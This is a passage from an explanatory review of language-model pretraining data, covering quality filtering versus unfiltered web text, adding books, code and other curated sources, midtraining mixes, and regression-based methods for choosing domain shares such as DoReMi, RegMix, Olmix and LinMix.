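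A shuffled page can help because it still shows which words occur together. If a page contains the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", a model can learn that "France" and "Paris" are related even when the words are out of order. The shuffled pages came from outside the original sample, so they added vocabulary and associations that the model could not have learned by repeating the sample.

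Mohri and colleagues did find one effect of the junk: when they measured the loss on only the first token of each page, the model trained with 200% extra shuffled text lost its advantage. At that point there is no context to show whether the page is normal or shuffled, so the model's prediction has to allow for both. After some words of normal text, the context shows which kind of page it is, and the model can predict accordingly.

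### Why a larger model can cope

Mohri and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of this behavior. Suppose that text comes in several kinds, each with its own pattern linking inputs to outputs, and that the inputs of different kinds never overlap. The learner is a linear map of rank r, which means that it can hold at most r independent patterns. They prove that its lowest possible squared error is

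error = (σ²_{r+1} + σ²_{r+2} + …) + noise

The numbers σ₁, σ₂ and so on measure the strength of the patterns in the whole mixture, in decreasing order. More common kinds of text have more weight. The learner does best by storing the r strongest patterns, and the rest become error.

In an invented example, each kind of text has one pattern, with a σ² of 9 for junk and 4 and 1 for two useful kinds. A learner of rank 2 stores the junk and the stronger useful pattern, which leaves an error of 1 from the weaker useful one. Filtering out the junk lets this learner store both useful patterns. A learner of rank 3 can store all three patterns, so filtering doesn't help it.

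This matches the experiments if the number of parameters is treated as the equivalent of rank. It also fits the first-token result, because the proof assumes the learner can tell the inputs apart, which it cannot do at the start of a page. But a transformer is not a linear map, and the different kinds of real web pages overlap. The proof also assumes unlimited data, so it explains why junk might stop hurting but not why real low-quality pages would help. Mohri and colleagues present the proof as an explanation after the fact.

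### Text that is wrong

A false statement in well-written text is more dangerous than nonsense because the model has no way to distinguish it from a true one. Enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" would teach a model of any size the wrong answer. Mohri and colleagues argue that Common Crawl has little such text. They searched it for pages with keywords from MMLU questions and had GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. Questions on world religions had 5.89 supporting pages each on average and no contradicting ones. Medical genetics, the worst of the four subjects, averaged 2.80 supporting and 0.23 contradicting pages per question. Most of the pages did neither. This was a small check on subjects chosen for their rare keywords, and the results could be worse for contested topics.

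They also worked out when filtering should help with wrong answers. In their simplified model, a language model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the relevant training text. Let p be the share that supports the right answer, c the fraction of that correct text that survives the filter, and w the fraction of the wrong text that survives. The filter then reduces the loss by

−ln(p + (1 − p) × w / c)

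If 90% of the relevant text is right and the filter keeps half of the right text but only a quarter of the wrong text, the loss falls by 0.05. Even a perfect filter could reduce it by only 0.11. If a very strict filter keeps 2% of the right text and 4% of the wrong text, the loss rises by 0.10. The usual filters score style and subject matter, not truth, so they won't necessarily keep a smaller share of the wrong text than of the right text.

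### From 10 billion tokens to 240 trillion

The crossing point comes later as the sample grows. Mohri and colleagues measured this by comparing unfiltered text only with text filtered by RefinedWeb's rules. With a 1-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text became better after about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion, and ten passes through 10 billion. A sample 15 times as large thus needed about 150 times as many training tokens. Larger models needed fewer passes. An 80-million-parameter model reached a crossing point on the smallest sample but not on the largest. Training for more than about 100 passes can also make the loss rise again, so unfiltered text may never become better if the crossing point would come that late.

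They then estimated how much compute it would take for the full 240-trillion-token pool to beat RefinedWeb's rules. For each model size, they looked for the sample size at which the crossing point met a chosen condition, and fitted a power law between that sample size and the compute used. They did this with two different conditions:

- The model trains on 600 tokens per parameter, a ratio they took from DeepSeek V4, a recent Chinese model.
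- The model makes exactly four passes through the sample.

Both lines fit the points closely, with R² above 0.99, and both reach 240 trillion tokens near 10³⁰ operations. That is about 2,000 times the compute used in the largest current training runs, which Mohri and colleagues put at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

Both conditions lead to 10³⁰ operations, but for models that differ tenfold in size, which makes the agreement less reassuring. With 600 tokens per parameter, the model would have about 17 trillion parameters and make some 40 passes through the pool. With four passes, it would have about 170 trillion parameters. The full pool is also 24,000 times larger than the largest sample in the experiments, and some of the crossing points are estimates made by extending a loss curve beyond the end of the run. The estimate is useful mainly for showing that unfiltered text won't be the best choice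 for any model that developers could train soon.

Mohri and colleagues list other limits. All their models are dense transformers, which use every parameter for every prediction. Designs that use only some of their parameters for each prediction might be less stable on raw text. They did not change the data during training or fine-tune the models afterwards. Machine-written text could delay the crossing point by increasing the supply of good tokens. A small random sample also has far fewer duplicates than the full crawl, and the pool has little AI-generated text because it ends before 2023. Mohri and colleagues still expect filtering to matter whenever compute is limited.

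### Which resource is scarce?

The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they worked under different limits. In DCLM and BETR, compute was scarce and text was plentiful, so every token from a poor page took the place of one from a good page, and a strict filter worked best. Goyal and colleagues had compute to spare but a fixed pool of text, and the good data became less useful as it was repeated. Mohri and colleagues almost entirely removed the limit on compute and found that using all the text was best, provided that the model was large enough. Their smallest model had the same text and ample compute but too few parameters, and it still did better with filtered data. Gao's result is separate, since the problem there was the score used for filtering.

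A small model on a long training run is the hardest case, because it is short of both parameters and good text. If the supply of text were unlimited, the fixed-size formula of Mizrahi and colleagues would give a cutoff of roughly the top 13% of Nemotron-CC for a 6.6-billion-parameter model, even on a run of 15 trillion tokens. But the top 10% of that pool holds only 630 billion tokens, so the run would go through them about 24 times. The developer then has to loosen the filter, find more good text or accept the repetition.

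Dropping the filter is unlikely to help such a model. When Mohri and colleagues trained an 80-million-parameter model on the 10-billion-token sample, which held 125 tokens per parameter, unfiltered text never overtook text filtered by RefinedWeb's rules. The full pool holds far more, about 34,000 tokens per parameter for a 7-billion-parameter model.

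## Does adding books, code and encyclopedias to web text help?

A developer who runs short of good web text can turn to books, encyclopedias, scientific papers and computer code. For years, developers assumed that a strong model needed such sources. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) compares the training mixes of well-known models. General web crawls supplied only 27% of the tokens for Google's PaLM, which drew half its text from conversations. They supplied 60% for GPT-3, 82% for Meta's first Llama model and 84% for Falcon, the model family for which Penedo and colleagues had built RefinedWeb.

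### Two comparisons that seem to disagree

*What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares 1.3-billion-parameter models trained to help design the much larger BLOOM. Each was trained on 112 billion tokens from one of three corpora: The Pile, which combines 22 sources, or C4 or OSCAR, which both come entirely from Common Crawl. Average zero-shot accuracy over 27 tasks was 42.79% for The Pile, 42.77% for C4 and 41.72% for OSCAR, compared with 33.3% for guessing. These results are decent evidence that OSCAR was a weak corpus. They give almost no support to the paper's conclusion that web text combined with curated sources works better than Common Crawl alone, because C4 trailed The Pile by only 0.02 points.

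A year later, Penedo and colleagues found that models trained on RefinedWeb, which contains only web text, scored higher than models trained on The Pile. The averages were 56.2% and 53.4% with 1 billion parameters, and 59.8% and 57.9% with 3 billion. Almazrouei and colleagues put the standard deviation of these averages at 0.69 points, so the 2.8-point gap between the smaller models is unlikely to be chance. C4 also beat The Pile by 2.3 points in the smaller models, although the two had tied in the earlier study by Le Scao and colleagues, which used different tests and trained on about four times as many tokens. Short training can't fully explain RefinedWeb's lead, because RefinedWeb also beat The Pile when 1-billion-parameter models trained on 350 billion tokens of each.

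Applying RefinedWeb's rules and deduplication to The Pile closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between the smaller models, so much of RefinedWeb's lead came from cleaning. Researchers have to clean all the sources in a similar way to find out what the sources themselves contribute.

### Replacing web text with other sources

Almazrouei and colleagues did this with 1-billion-parameter models trained on 30 billion tokens. They replaced 1%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the RefinedWeb text with text from one other category, after similar filtering and deduplication. The categories were:

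- books from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly out-of-copyright works
- conversations from Reddit, Hacker News, Stack Overflow, chat logs and subtitles
- technical text from arXiv, medical papers and patents

Replacing some or all of the web text with any other category did not clearly improve average zero-shot accuracy on seven tasks, most of them common-sense questions. Accuracy fell noticeably once books or technical text made up more than half of the mix. Conversations lowered accuracy the least of any category when they replaced all the web text.

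Almazrouei and colleagues blame "mode collapse", meaning that a single type of source is much less varied than the web, but they did not test this explanation directly. Conversations may have given better results because they were the most varied category, or because they contain questions and answers, as the tests do.

The tests also used short prompts, and Almazrouei and colleagues note that books might help a model connect distant parts of a long text. They expect specialist sources to help with highly technical tasks. Despite their results, they took 16% of Falcon's final mix from outside the web crawl: 6% books, 5% conversations, 3% code and 2% technical text.

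### It depends on the web text

In DCLM, Li and colleagues also varied the quality of the web text. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on four web corpora, first alone and then with a third of the tokens replaced by Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, arXiv and GitHub. They took the proportions from Meta's first Llama model.

| Web text | CORE, web only | CORE, with curated sources | Change in CORE | Change over all 53 tasks |
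|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 23.7 | 25.9 | +2.2 | +0.8 |
| RedPajama, web part | 24.0 | 25.7 | +1.7 | +1.4 |
| RefinedWeb | 25.1 | 26.5 | +1.4 | +0.2 |
| DCLM | 31.1 | 29.9 | −1.2 | −1.0 |

The same curated sources helped the three weaker corpora and hurt the strongest one. If a mix's score is roughly the weighted average of its parts' scores, the curated third would score between about 28 and 30 CORE points in all four cases. That is better than C4 or RefinedWeb but worse than DCLM's filtered pages, so whether adding it helps depends on which web text it replaces.

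This resolves much of the disagreement, but adding other sources to RefinedWeb raised the score by 1.4 points here and produced no clear gain in the Falcon experiment. The results may differ because Li and colleagues added five sources together, including code, while Almazrouei and colleagues added one category at a time. Almazrouei and colleagues could also have missed a gain this small, because they judged differences against a band of three standard deviations.

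To test whether the curated sources hurt DCLM only because they had not gone through its quality classifier, Li and colleagues filtered each source with the classifier and added it separately. CORE was 31.7 for DCLM alone, 31.5 with arXiv, 31.0 with Wikipedia, 30.6 with books and 30.0 with GitHub. None of the four raised the score, though the drops for arXiv and Wikipedia may be chance, since DCLM alone had scored 31.1 in the other experiment. However, the classifier had learned to recognize answers and simple explanations, so it was an odd choice for filtering novels and computer code.

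### Skills that need their own sources

CORE mostly measures language understanding, so a model trained on the top-scoring corpus can still be bad at programming. Taking this into account, Li and colleagues added code and mathematical text to DCLM's 3.8 trillion tokens to train their largest model, bringing the total to 4.1 trillion. They did this even though their experiment had shown that curated sources lowered the average score.

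Adding code to the training data greatly improves a model's ability to program. In *To Code, or Not To Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2024) trained models with 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found that adding code improved performance on code tasks as much as 12-fold over training on text alone. Web crawls contain some code, but some filters, such as C4's, are designed to remove pages that appear to contain code.

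Scientific text can help with specialist knowledge, though the measured gains are smaller. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, reports a test of pages from hand-picked scientific, educational and general websites. Using these pages late in training raised scores on science questions, other multiple-choice questions and mathematics by about two points each, compared with ordinary web pages. These were still web pages, so selecting sites carefully can provide some of the benefit of adding a separate collection.

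### Does code help with anything besides code?

Many developers have suspected that code teaches models to reason, because it follows strict rules and keeps combining the same names and functions in new ways. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) reports that a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on text and code did better on most reasoning tasks than a model of the same size trained only on text. But Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, point out that the model trained with code also had more training data, about 42 billion tokens compared with about 26.5 billion. The models' designs and training settings also differed slightly.

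Petty and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment with models of 374 million parameters, using C4 for text and GitHub files for code. Adding code to a fixed token budget also removes text, so they tested two arrangements:

- **Fixed total:** every model trained on 132 billion tokens, of which code made up between 0% and 90%.
- **Fixed text:** every model trained on 132 billion tokens of text, with up to another 132 billion tokens of code on top.

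They trained five models for each mix, and for the second arrangement also trained text-only models for equally long.

Code helped most on tasks with structured answers. In one test, COGS, a model must turn a sentence such as "A hedgehog ate the cake" into a logical formula, and some sentences combine familiar words and grammar in new ways. On the harder sentences in a simplified version of COGS, the trend line rose by about 15 points from no code to all code when the total amount of data was fixed, and by about 17 when the amount of text was fixed. The share of formulas with balanced brackets hardly changed, so the gain did not come just from closing brackets more reliably. Scores on multiple-choice arithmetic also improved, but when the total was fixed they peaked at 40% to 50% code.

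Other abilities got worse. Models trained on more code were worse at turning active sentences into passive ones, at finding the meaning that related words share, and at general knowledge, such as how many legs a horse has. They also got worse at these tasks when the amount of text stayed the same, so a shortage of text can't be the only cause.

Petty and colleagues then tested the models on BigBench, a collection of 204 varied tasks, leaving out those about code. More code made the results more uneven and produced larger gains on the tasks that benefited most. They conclude that code helps on balance, but the average effect was not statistically significant in the multiple-choice test they describe in detail. The evidence that code improves reasoning in general is therefore weaker than their conclusion suggests, at least for models this small.

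Aryabumi and colleagues report more positive results from adding code, with relative gains over text-only training of up to 8.2% in language reasoning and 4.2% in world knowledge. An 8.2% relative gain would raise a score of 50% to about 54%. The gain in world knowledge seems to contradict Petty and colleagues' findings. But Petty and colleagues note that Aryabumi and colleagues also saw world knowledge decline as the share of code increased, and language performance fall above 25% code. So a moderate amount of code could help while a larger amount does harm.

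HellaSwag seems especially sensitive to added code. When Almazrouei and colleagues replaced 5% of Falcon's web text with code, a broad average of English tasks barely moved, from 53.7% to 53.6%. A narrower average fell from 49.2% to 48.5%, mostly because of HellaSwag. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares mixes with 25%, 35% and 45% code. In 1-billion-parameter models, the correlation between the share of code and accuracy was −0.94 for HellaSwag and −0.77 for PIQA, but +0.51 for SocialIQA. The negative correlations may arise because code contains few descriptions of physical events. However, these correlations rest on only three levels of code, and the paper warns that effects in small models may not carry over to larger ones.

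### Changing the mix late in training

Developers can change the mix during training. Olmo 3 trained on 5.9 trillion tokens in its main stage, then on 100 billion tokens of a very different mix in a stage called midtraining.

| Type of text | Main stage | Midtraining |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 76.1% | 27.5% |
| Academic papers and other PDFs | 14.4% | 5.0% |
| Code | 6.9% | 20.0% |
| Mathematics | 2.6% | 19.2% |
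| Questions and answers, instructions, worked reasoning | none | 28.3% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | none |

Wikipedia made up 3% of GPT-3's training mix. Olmo 3's developers saved small, valuable sources for midtraining because a few billion tokens have little effect among trillions. They also kept question-and-answer sets out of the main stage, partly because these raise test scores so much that they would hide the effects of other sources. Most of the mathematics and question-and-answer text in midtraining was machine-written.

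Short runs at this point can change a model's abilities considerably. After a run of 5 billion tokens that included machine-written reasoning about mathematics and code, a model scored 26.8% on GSM8K, compared with 18.4% after the same amount of web text. Its score on HumanEval, a programming test, was 19.5% instead of 7.9%, but its MMLU score was 1.5 points lower.

The developers also tried training on two lopsided mixes for the full 100 billion tokens. One left out mathematics, code and worked reasoning, and the other left out question-and-answer sets and instructions. Both kept some web text.

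| Midtraining mix | Science questions | Other multiple choice | General question answering | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without mathematics, code and reasoning | 66.3 | 78.1 | 72.5 | 27.5 | 11.9 |
| Without questions and instructions | 62.5 | 69.6 | 65.9 | 60.8 | 35.6 |
| Final mix | 66.4 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 57.3 | 31.2 |

Leaving mathematics, code and reasoning data out of the final mix more than halved scores on mathematics and code, and barely improved other scores. Raising the shares of these sources above their levels in that mix did lower other scores, but it is unclear from the runs whether the cause was the extra code and mathematics or the loss of practice with questions.

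Some of the gain in mathematics also comes from practice for the tests. To make one source, the developers generated 100 similar problems from each of the 7,500 training examples in MATH, a set of competition problems, and wrote out solutions. A short training run with this material raised the model's MATH score by 13.2 points.

Other open models follow a similar plan. Hugging Face trained *SmolLM3*, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 11.2 trillion tokens in three stages. According to Weights & Biases, a machine-learning software company, the first 8 trillion tokens were 85% web text and 12% code, and the shares of code and mathematics rose in later stages. Li and colleagues likewise finished training their largest DCLM model on a mix that was 30% mathematics.

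Changes to the data mix late in training don't always work as well for another model. Olmo 3 had a further stage for long inputs, which used 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents and midtraining text. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding Olmo 3's long-document mix to another model's mix without changing anything else. Scores on RULER, a test of long inputs, fell by 2 to 3 points at every length, and most of the other mixes the team tried gave very similar results.

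## How are the shares of sources and topics chosen?

Before the main stage of training, developers have to decide how much of the mix should be code, mathematics, academic papers or web pages on each subject. A mix of m domains is a list of shares p₁, …, pₘ, none below zero, that add up to 1. The best mix gives the lowest average loss over n chosen tasks:

p* = the mix p that minimizes [L₁(p) + L₂(p) + … + Lₙ(p)] / n

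Here Lᵢ(p) is the loss on task i of the full-size model after training on mix p. Measuring it for one mix takes a complete training run, and 24 topics can be combined in about 93 million mixes even if shares vary only in steps of 10%.

Simple rules can set the shares without a search. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a survey by Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), describes giving every domain the same share, or giving each domain its share of the available text (the natural distribution). Temperature sampling is a compromise between the two that raises each natural share to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. With T = 2, natural shares of 90% and 10% become 75% and 25%. Multilingual models commonly use a T between 1.4 and 3.3 to give more weight to languages with little text. These rules need no extra computation, but they ignore how useful each domain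 is.

### Raising the share of what a small model has yet to learn

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, set the shares using two small models and no benchmark questions. They first trained a reference model with 280 million parameters on The Pile's default mix. Then they trained a proxy model of the same size, whose domain weights changed as it learned. Its objective was

min over θ, max over α: Σ αᵢ × (proxy's loss on domain i − reference's loss on domain i)

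where θ stands for the proxy's parameters and α for the shares. The maximization puts weight on the domain where the proxy lags furthest behind the reference, and training then reduces that gap. The shares move gradually. At each step, the algorithm multiplies each share by e raised to that domain's gap, then rescales. If two domains have equal shares and gaps of 0.3 and 0.1, one step moves the shares to 55% and 45%. The final mix is the average over the whole run.

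Subtracting the reference model's loss keeps the algorithm from increasing the share of text that no model could predict. Both models have a high loss on a list of random serial numbers, for example, so the difference is small and the share of such text doesn't grow. Xie and colleagues got worse results when they used only one of the two losses.

An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the new mix scored 6.5 points higher on average over five tasks than one trained on the default mix. It reached the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Training the two small models took 8% as much compute as training the large one. Loss was lower than with the default mix in all 22 of The Pile's domains, including those whose shares had shrunk.

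Most of the change was a move towards web text. Common Crawl pages rose from 11% to 61% of the mix's tokens, while arXiv papers fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. Some of the gain may therefore come from correcting a default mix that had too little web text, which would fit RefinedWeb's lead over The Pile. The gain was smaller on the eight sources of Google's GLaM dataset, although the shares from a second round of DoReMi performed as well as those GLaM's developers had tuned on the test tasks.

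The method is also sensitive to the proxy's size. With a 1-billion-parameter proxy, the algorithm favoured Reddit-linked pages over Common Crawl, and the 8-billion-parameter model's average loss was 1.54. The loss was 1.40 with the smaller proxy and 1.64 with the default mix. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that existing mixing methods all assume some relationship between shares and loss but set its parameters inaccurately, which helps explain their inconsistent results. The paper's own method re-estimates the relationship throughout training and adjusts the shares accordingly.

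### Many small runs and a regression

In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) replaced the two long proxy runs with 512 very short ones. Each run trained a model with a nominal 1 million parameters on 1 billion tokens from a different random mix of 17 Pile sources. They fitted a regression that predicts loss from each source's share of the mix, used it to score many candidate mixes, and averaged the 100 with the lowest predicted loss. The 512 runs took about 2% as much compute in total as training a single model with 1 billion parameters.

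RegMix trained 64 models with 1 billion parameters, each on a different mix, to check that small models rank mixes as larger ones do. The rank correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.97 when the regression used decision trees and 0.88 when it was linear. The mix RegMix chose gave a lower loss than any of the 64. RegMix also matched or beat DoReMi's results with a tenth of the compute.

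The mix made a large difference to scores on some tests. Across the 64 models, LAMBADA scores ranged from 18.9% to 33.5% and HellaSwag scores from 33.0% to 43.4%, but SocialIQA scores ranged only from 32.4% to 33.9%. Many of these random mixes were more lopsided than a developer would choose, so the ranges overstate how much careful tuning can improve scores.

*Nemotron-CLIMB* (2025) describes a version that searches in several rounds and mixes clusters of similar pages instead of named sources. A model of about 1 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens of the resulting mix, scored on average 2.0% higher than Meta's similarly sized Llama 3.2. The two models differ in many ways besides their data mix, so this is weak evidence for the search method.

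### Dividing the web into topics and formats

A corpus made entirely from Common Crawl has no named sources to rebalance. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, therefore divided web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, a system they call WebOrganizer. A recipe, for example, has a food topic and a tutorial format. The team used Llama models to label about a million pages, trained a classifier with 140 million parameters on those labels, and used it to label a corpus of 200 billion tokens. Topic and format were nearly independent. Automatically clustering pages by their embeddings mostly recovered the topics but missed the formats.

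Wettig and colleagues then used RegMix to look for shares that lowered the loss on correct answers to MMLU and HellaSwag questions. The two tests called for very different mixes. For MMLU, the regression favoured science and technology, history and health, and the formats of academic writing and question-and-answer forums. For HellaSwag, it favoured home and hobbies, fashion and beauty, and tutorials. They aimed for the average of both tests, and combined the two sets of shares by multiplying each topic's share by each format's share. These are the results for 1-billion-parameter models trained on 29 billion tokens:

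| Training text | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural distribution | 30.3% | 57.5% | 51.6% |
| Topics rebalanced | 31.4% | 56.2% | 53.7% |
| Formats rebalanced | 31.7% | 60.9% | 53.4% |
| Both rebalanced | 32.7% | 60.1% | 54.6% |
| FineWeb-Edu's classifier | 34.3% | 56.0% | 54.2% |
| FineWeb-Edu's classifier, both rebalanced | 34.2% | 62.5% | 56.2% |
| DCLM's classifier | 33.4% | 59.0% | 55.1% |
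| DCLM's classifier, both rebalanced | 33.8% | 63.1% | 56.1% |

Rebalancing improved the average score about as much as FineWeb-Edu's classifier did, and using both improved it further. When both are used, the mix sets how many tokens come from each topic and format, and the classifier selects the best pages within each. Most of the gain from adding rebalancing to FineWeb-Edu's classifier came from HellaSwag and PIQA, where the classifier alone had lowered scores.

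Without a classifier, rebalancing also raised scores on the seven tests it had not targeted, by 3.2 points on average. But the average gain was 5.8 points on the three science tests and only 1.3 on the other four, similar to the pattern for quality filters.

A quality classifier also changes the mix of topics, because it rejects more pages on some topics than on others. Wettig and colleagues picked pages at random while matching the topic and format shares of FineWeb-Edu's selection. These pages gave 84% of the classifier's average gain. The same experiment with DCLM's classifier gave only 35%. So FineWeb-Edu's classifier seems to work largely by choosing topics and formats, while DCLM's relies more on finding better pages within them.

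### A formula for the loss

Regression with decision trees needs many runs because it assumes little about how loss depends on the mix. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixing Laws*, proposed a specific formula:

loss = c + k × exp(t₁p₁ + t₂p₂ + … + tₘpₘ)

The constant c is the loss that no mix can remove. Each t measures the effect of one domain on one task, and a more negative t means the domain helps more. Ye and colleagues combined the formula with scaling laws for model size and training steps, so that they could predict the results of long runs of large models from short runs of small ones.

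Here is an example with invented numbers. A developer has web text, with share p₁, and code, with share p₂, and small runs have given these laws for two tasks:

- question answering: loss = 0.5 + 2 × exp(−3p₁ − p₂)
- programming: loss = 0.3 + exp(−p₁ − 3p₂)

| Web text | Code | Question answering | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.600 | 0.668 | 0.634 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.622 | 0.601 | 0.611 |
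| 80% | 20% | 0.649 | 0.547 | 0.598 |
| 67% | 33% | 0.693 | 0.490 | 0.591 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.771 | 0.435 | 0.603 |

The best mix for question answering alone would contain no code, and the best mix for programming alone would be all code. The average is lowest where the two slopes cancel out, at 4p₁ = 2 + ln 2, or about 67% web text. If the developer cared twice as much about programming, the best share of code would be higher.

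Other methods need fewer runs. *Chameleon* (2025) describes setting the shares from embeddings learned by a single proxy model, using about a hundredth of the compute needed to fit Ye and colleagues' laws. In models with 684 million parameters, Chameleon's mix gave lower perplexity than the laws' mix on books and web text, but higher perplexity on arXiv papers and code. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the laws' mix because its shares came from The Pile, while the test used SlimPajama.

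### How Olmo 3's developers chose its mix

In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) tested each step of the regression approach while developing Olmo 3. They recommend a formula close to that of Ye and colleagues. Because the shares add up to 1, adding ln k to every t makes k unnecessary. This leaves m + 1 unknown numbers for each task, so at least m + 1 runs are needed. About 3(m + 1) runs, or 75 for 24 topics, came close to the best result. With decision trees, even 118 runs were too few for a good fit.

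Chen, Murray and colleagues used proxies with 30 million parameters, trained on 3 billion tokens. The rank correlation with 1-billion-parameter models was about 0.90, but only 0.73 for proxies with 1 million parameters. RegMix had reported excellent predictions from "1M" models, but Chen, Murray and colleagues found from its public code that those models had closer to 15 million parameters, a size that also worked well in their own tests.

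They also limited how often training could repeat a source. With a limit of four passes, a domain with N tokens can make up at most 4N/R of a run that needs R tokens. Suppose the developer in the example plans to train on 1 trillion tokens but has only 50 billion tokens of code. The best mix, with 33% code, would go through the code between six and seven times. The limit reduces code to 20%, which raises the predicted average loss from 0.591 to 0.598. Applying the limit only when choosing the final mix worked better than also applying it to the small runs, probably because unrestricted runs cover a wider range of mixes.

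Models trained on mixes from a search that penalized distance from the natural distribution did better than models trained on the mix with the lowest predicted loss. This is because the fitted formulas contain errors, and an exact search picks mixes whose loss they underestimate.

Developers also keep adding and revising datasets, and repeating the whole search after each change takes a lot of computation. Chen, Murray and colleagues suggest keeping the ratios among unchanged domains fixed and treating those domains as a single domain. If three old domains have shares of 25%, 25% and 50%, and a new search gives them 40% together and a new domain 60%, the final shares are 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%.

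They tried this over five updates, which ended with 64 domains of web text, code, mathematics and scientific papers. The final test used 1-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens:

| Method | Small runs | Reduction in bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Full search after every update | 832 | 12.2% |
| Reuse most old ratios | 272 | 12.0% |
| Reuse all unaffected ratios | 216 | 11.6% |

The 12% reduction in bits per byte is an average over 52 tasks, relative to the natural distribution. It doesn't mean 12% more correct answers. The best mix found by reusing ratios reached the natural distribution's final score in about a third of the steps. Many of the tasks are mathematics and programming, and the natural distribution is mostly web pages, so some of the gain probably comes from training on more code and mathematics.

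By the 6ND estimate, a search with 272 runs at the recommended proxy size takes about a quarter of the compute used to train the billion-parameter model it is meant to improve, and a search with 832 runs takes three-quarters. For a model with 32 billion parameters and 6 trillion training tokens, like the larger Olmo 3, even 832 runs would take less than a thousandth of the training compute. The method therefore makes most sense for large models, where checking the chosen mix against alternatives is hardest.

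### Hundreds of domains

Dividing text more finely gives a developer more control but makes the regression harder. *LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) traces the problem to the random mixes used for the small runs. With hundreds of domains and a cap on each, the usual sampling method produces mixes close to the natural distribution. The proxies therefore perform about the same, and the regression has little variation to fit.

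LinMix puts the domains in random order and fills each to its cap until the shares reach 100%. With four domains each capped at 40%, the order B, D, A, C gives them shares of 40%, 40%, 20% and 0%. Nearly every domain is at its cap or absent, which makes its effect easy to see. The next run uses the reverse order. A linear regression then gives each domain a value, and the basic version of the final mix fills the most valuable domains first.

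With 24 topics, the choice of method made little difference to a 1-billion-parameter model, which scored 51.0% on ARC with LinMix, 49.6% with RegMix and 48.6% with Olmix. With 288 combinations of topic and format, the score was 51.1% with LinMix but fell to 44.9% with RegMix and 43.5% with Olmix, about the same as with the natural distribution. The finer division hardly changed LinMix's ARC score, but it raised its HellaSwag score from 56.8% to 61.5%.

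Baniecki and colleagues also trained 4-billion-parameter models on 80 billion tokens from a corpus with additional code and mathematics. LinMix scored 44.4% on MBPP programming exercises, while the alternatives all scored about 30%. On GSM8K, LinMix scored 33.7%, Olmix 29.4% and the natural distribution 21.4%.

Each of these models had a mix aimed at a single test, and each mix had only one run. The 24-topic mix for HellaSwag filled health, home and hobbies, food, and adult content to their caps, which would not suit a general-purpose model. When the target was loss on a broad collection of openly licensed text, LinMix's advantage was only 1.9% with 288 domains, and RegMix was slightly better with 24. LinMix is clearly better at handling many domains, but the evidence that it finds a better all-round mix is weaker.

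### Why small experiments mislead

Even a well-designed small experiment can point to the wrong mix if one source is scarce. A longer run at the same shares repeats that source more often, and the model eventually learns less from repeated text. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by mixing 117 million tokens of WikiText, a set of high-quality Wikipedia articles, with web text from FineWeb. They judged each mix by the loss on other WikiText articles.

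For a 1.17-billion-parameter model trained on 3.74 billion tokens, the best mix was 15% WikiText and 85% FineWeb, which goes through WikiText about five times. When the same experiment was run at a sixteenth of the length, with 232 million tokens, the best mix was WikiText alone. That mix goes through WikiText only twice in the short run, but would go through it 32 times in the full run. The short run's estimate of the best FineWeb share was therefore too low by 85 percentage points.

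The solution is to shrink the scarce source along with the run. If a run has T tokens, a source has n tokens and its share is h, then

number of passes = T × h / n

Dividing both T and n by 16 leaves the number of passes unchanged, so Zhou and colleagues used only a sixteenth of WikiText in the short run. This cut the error from 0.85 to 0.10. The same change cut the error from 0.70 to 0.15 when they used biomedical abstracts instead of WikiText.

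Matching the repetition rate mainly saves compute. Zhou and colleagues could also predict the best mix without matching, by fitting a trend to runs of different lengths. For WikiText, runs of two lengths gave an error of 0.09 but used 19% of the full run's tokens for each mix tested, compared with 6% with matching. Four lengths reduced the error to 0.014 but used 94%. Matching failed for a model with 30 million parameters, where the error was 0.55 with matching and 0.25 without it. This model did best with about 24 passes through WikiText, and a sixteenth of the source gave it too little distinct text.

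With two scarce sources and FineWeb, finding the best mix for a 757-million-parameter model required two matched run lengths rather than one. The experiments are still much smaller than real training runs. They also measure only loss on the scarce sources, so a mix chosen for benchmark scores might be different.

Olmix's cap would rule out 32 passes, but it doesn't remove the mismatch. A short proxy run may not repeat any text from a scarce source, so the regression can treat a fourth pass as being as useful as the first. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) instead describes using smaller models to fit a law for mixes with a limited amount of German or mathematical text, then using that law to predict the best share for a larger model.

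### Why the best mix changes with scale

The best shares can also depend on the size of the model. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) gives a formula that predicts loss from model size, the number of training tokens and the shares. When size and tokens were fixed, it predicted the loss on unseen mixes better than the exponential formula of Ye and colleagues in most cases. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) gives another formula that includes size, and reports better benchmark results than earlier methods on models with up to 55 billion parameters, of which 1.2 billion are active for each token.

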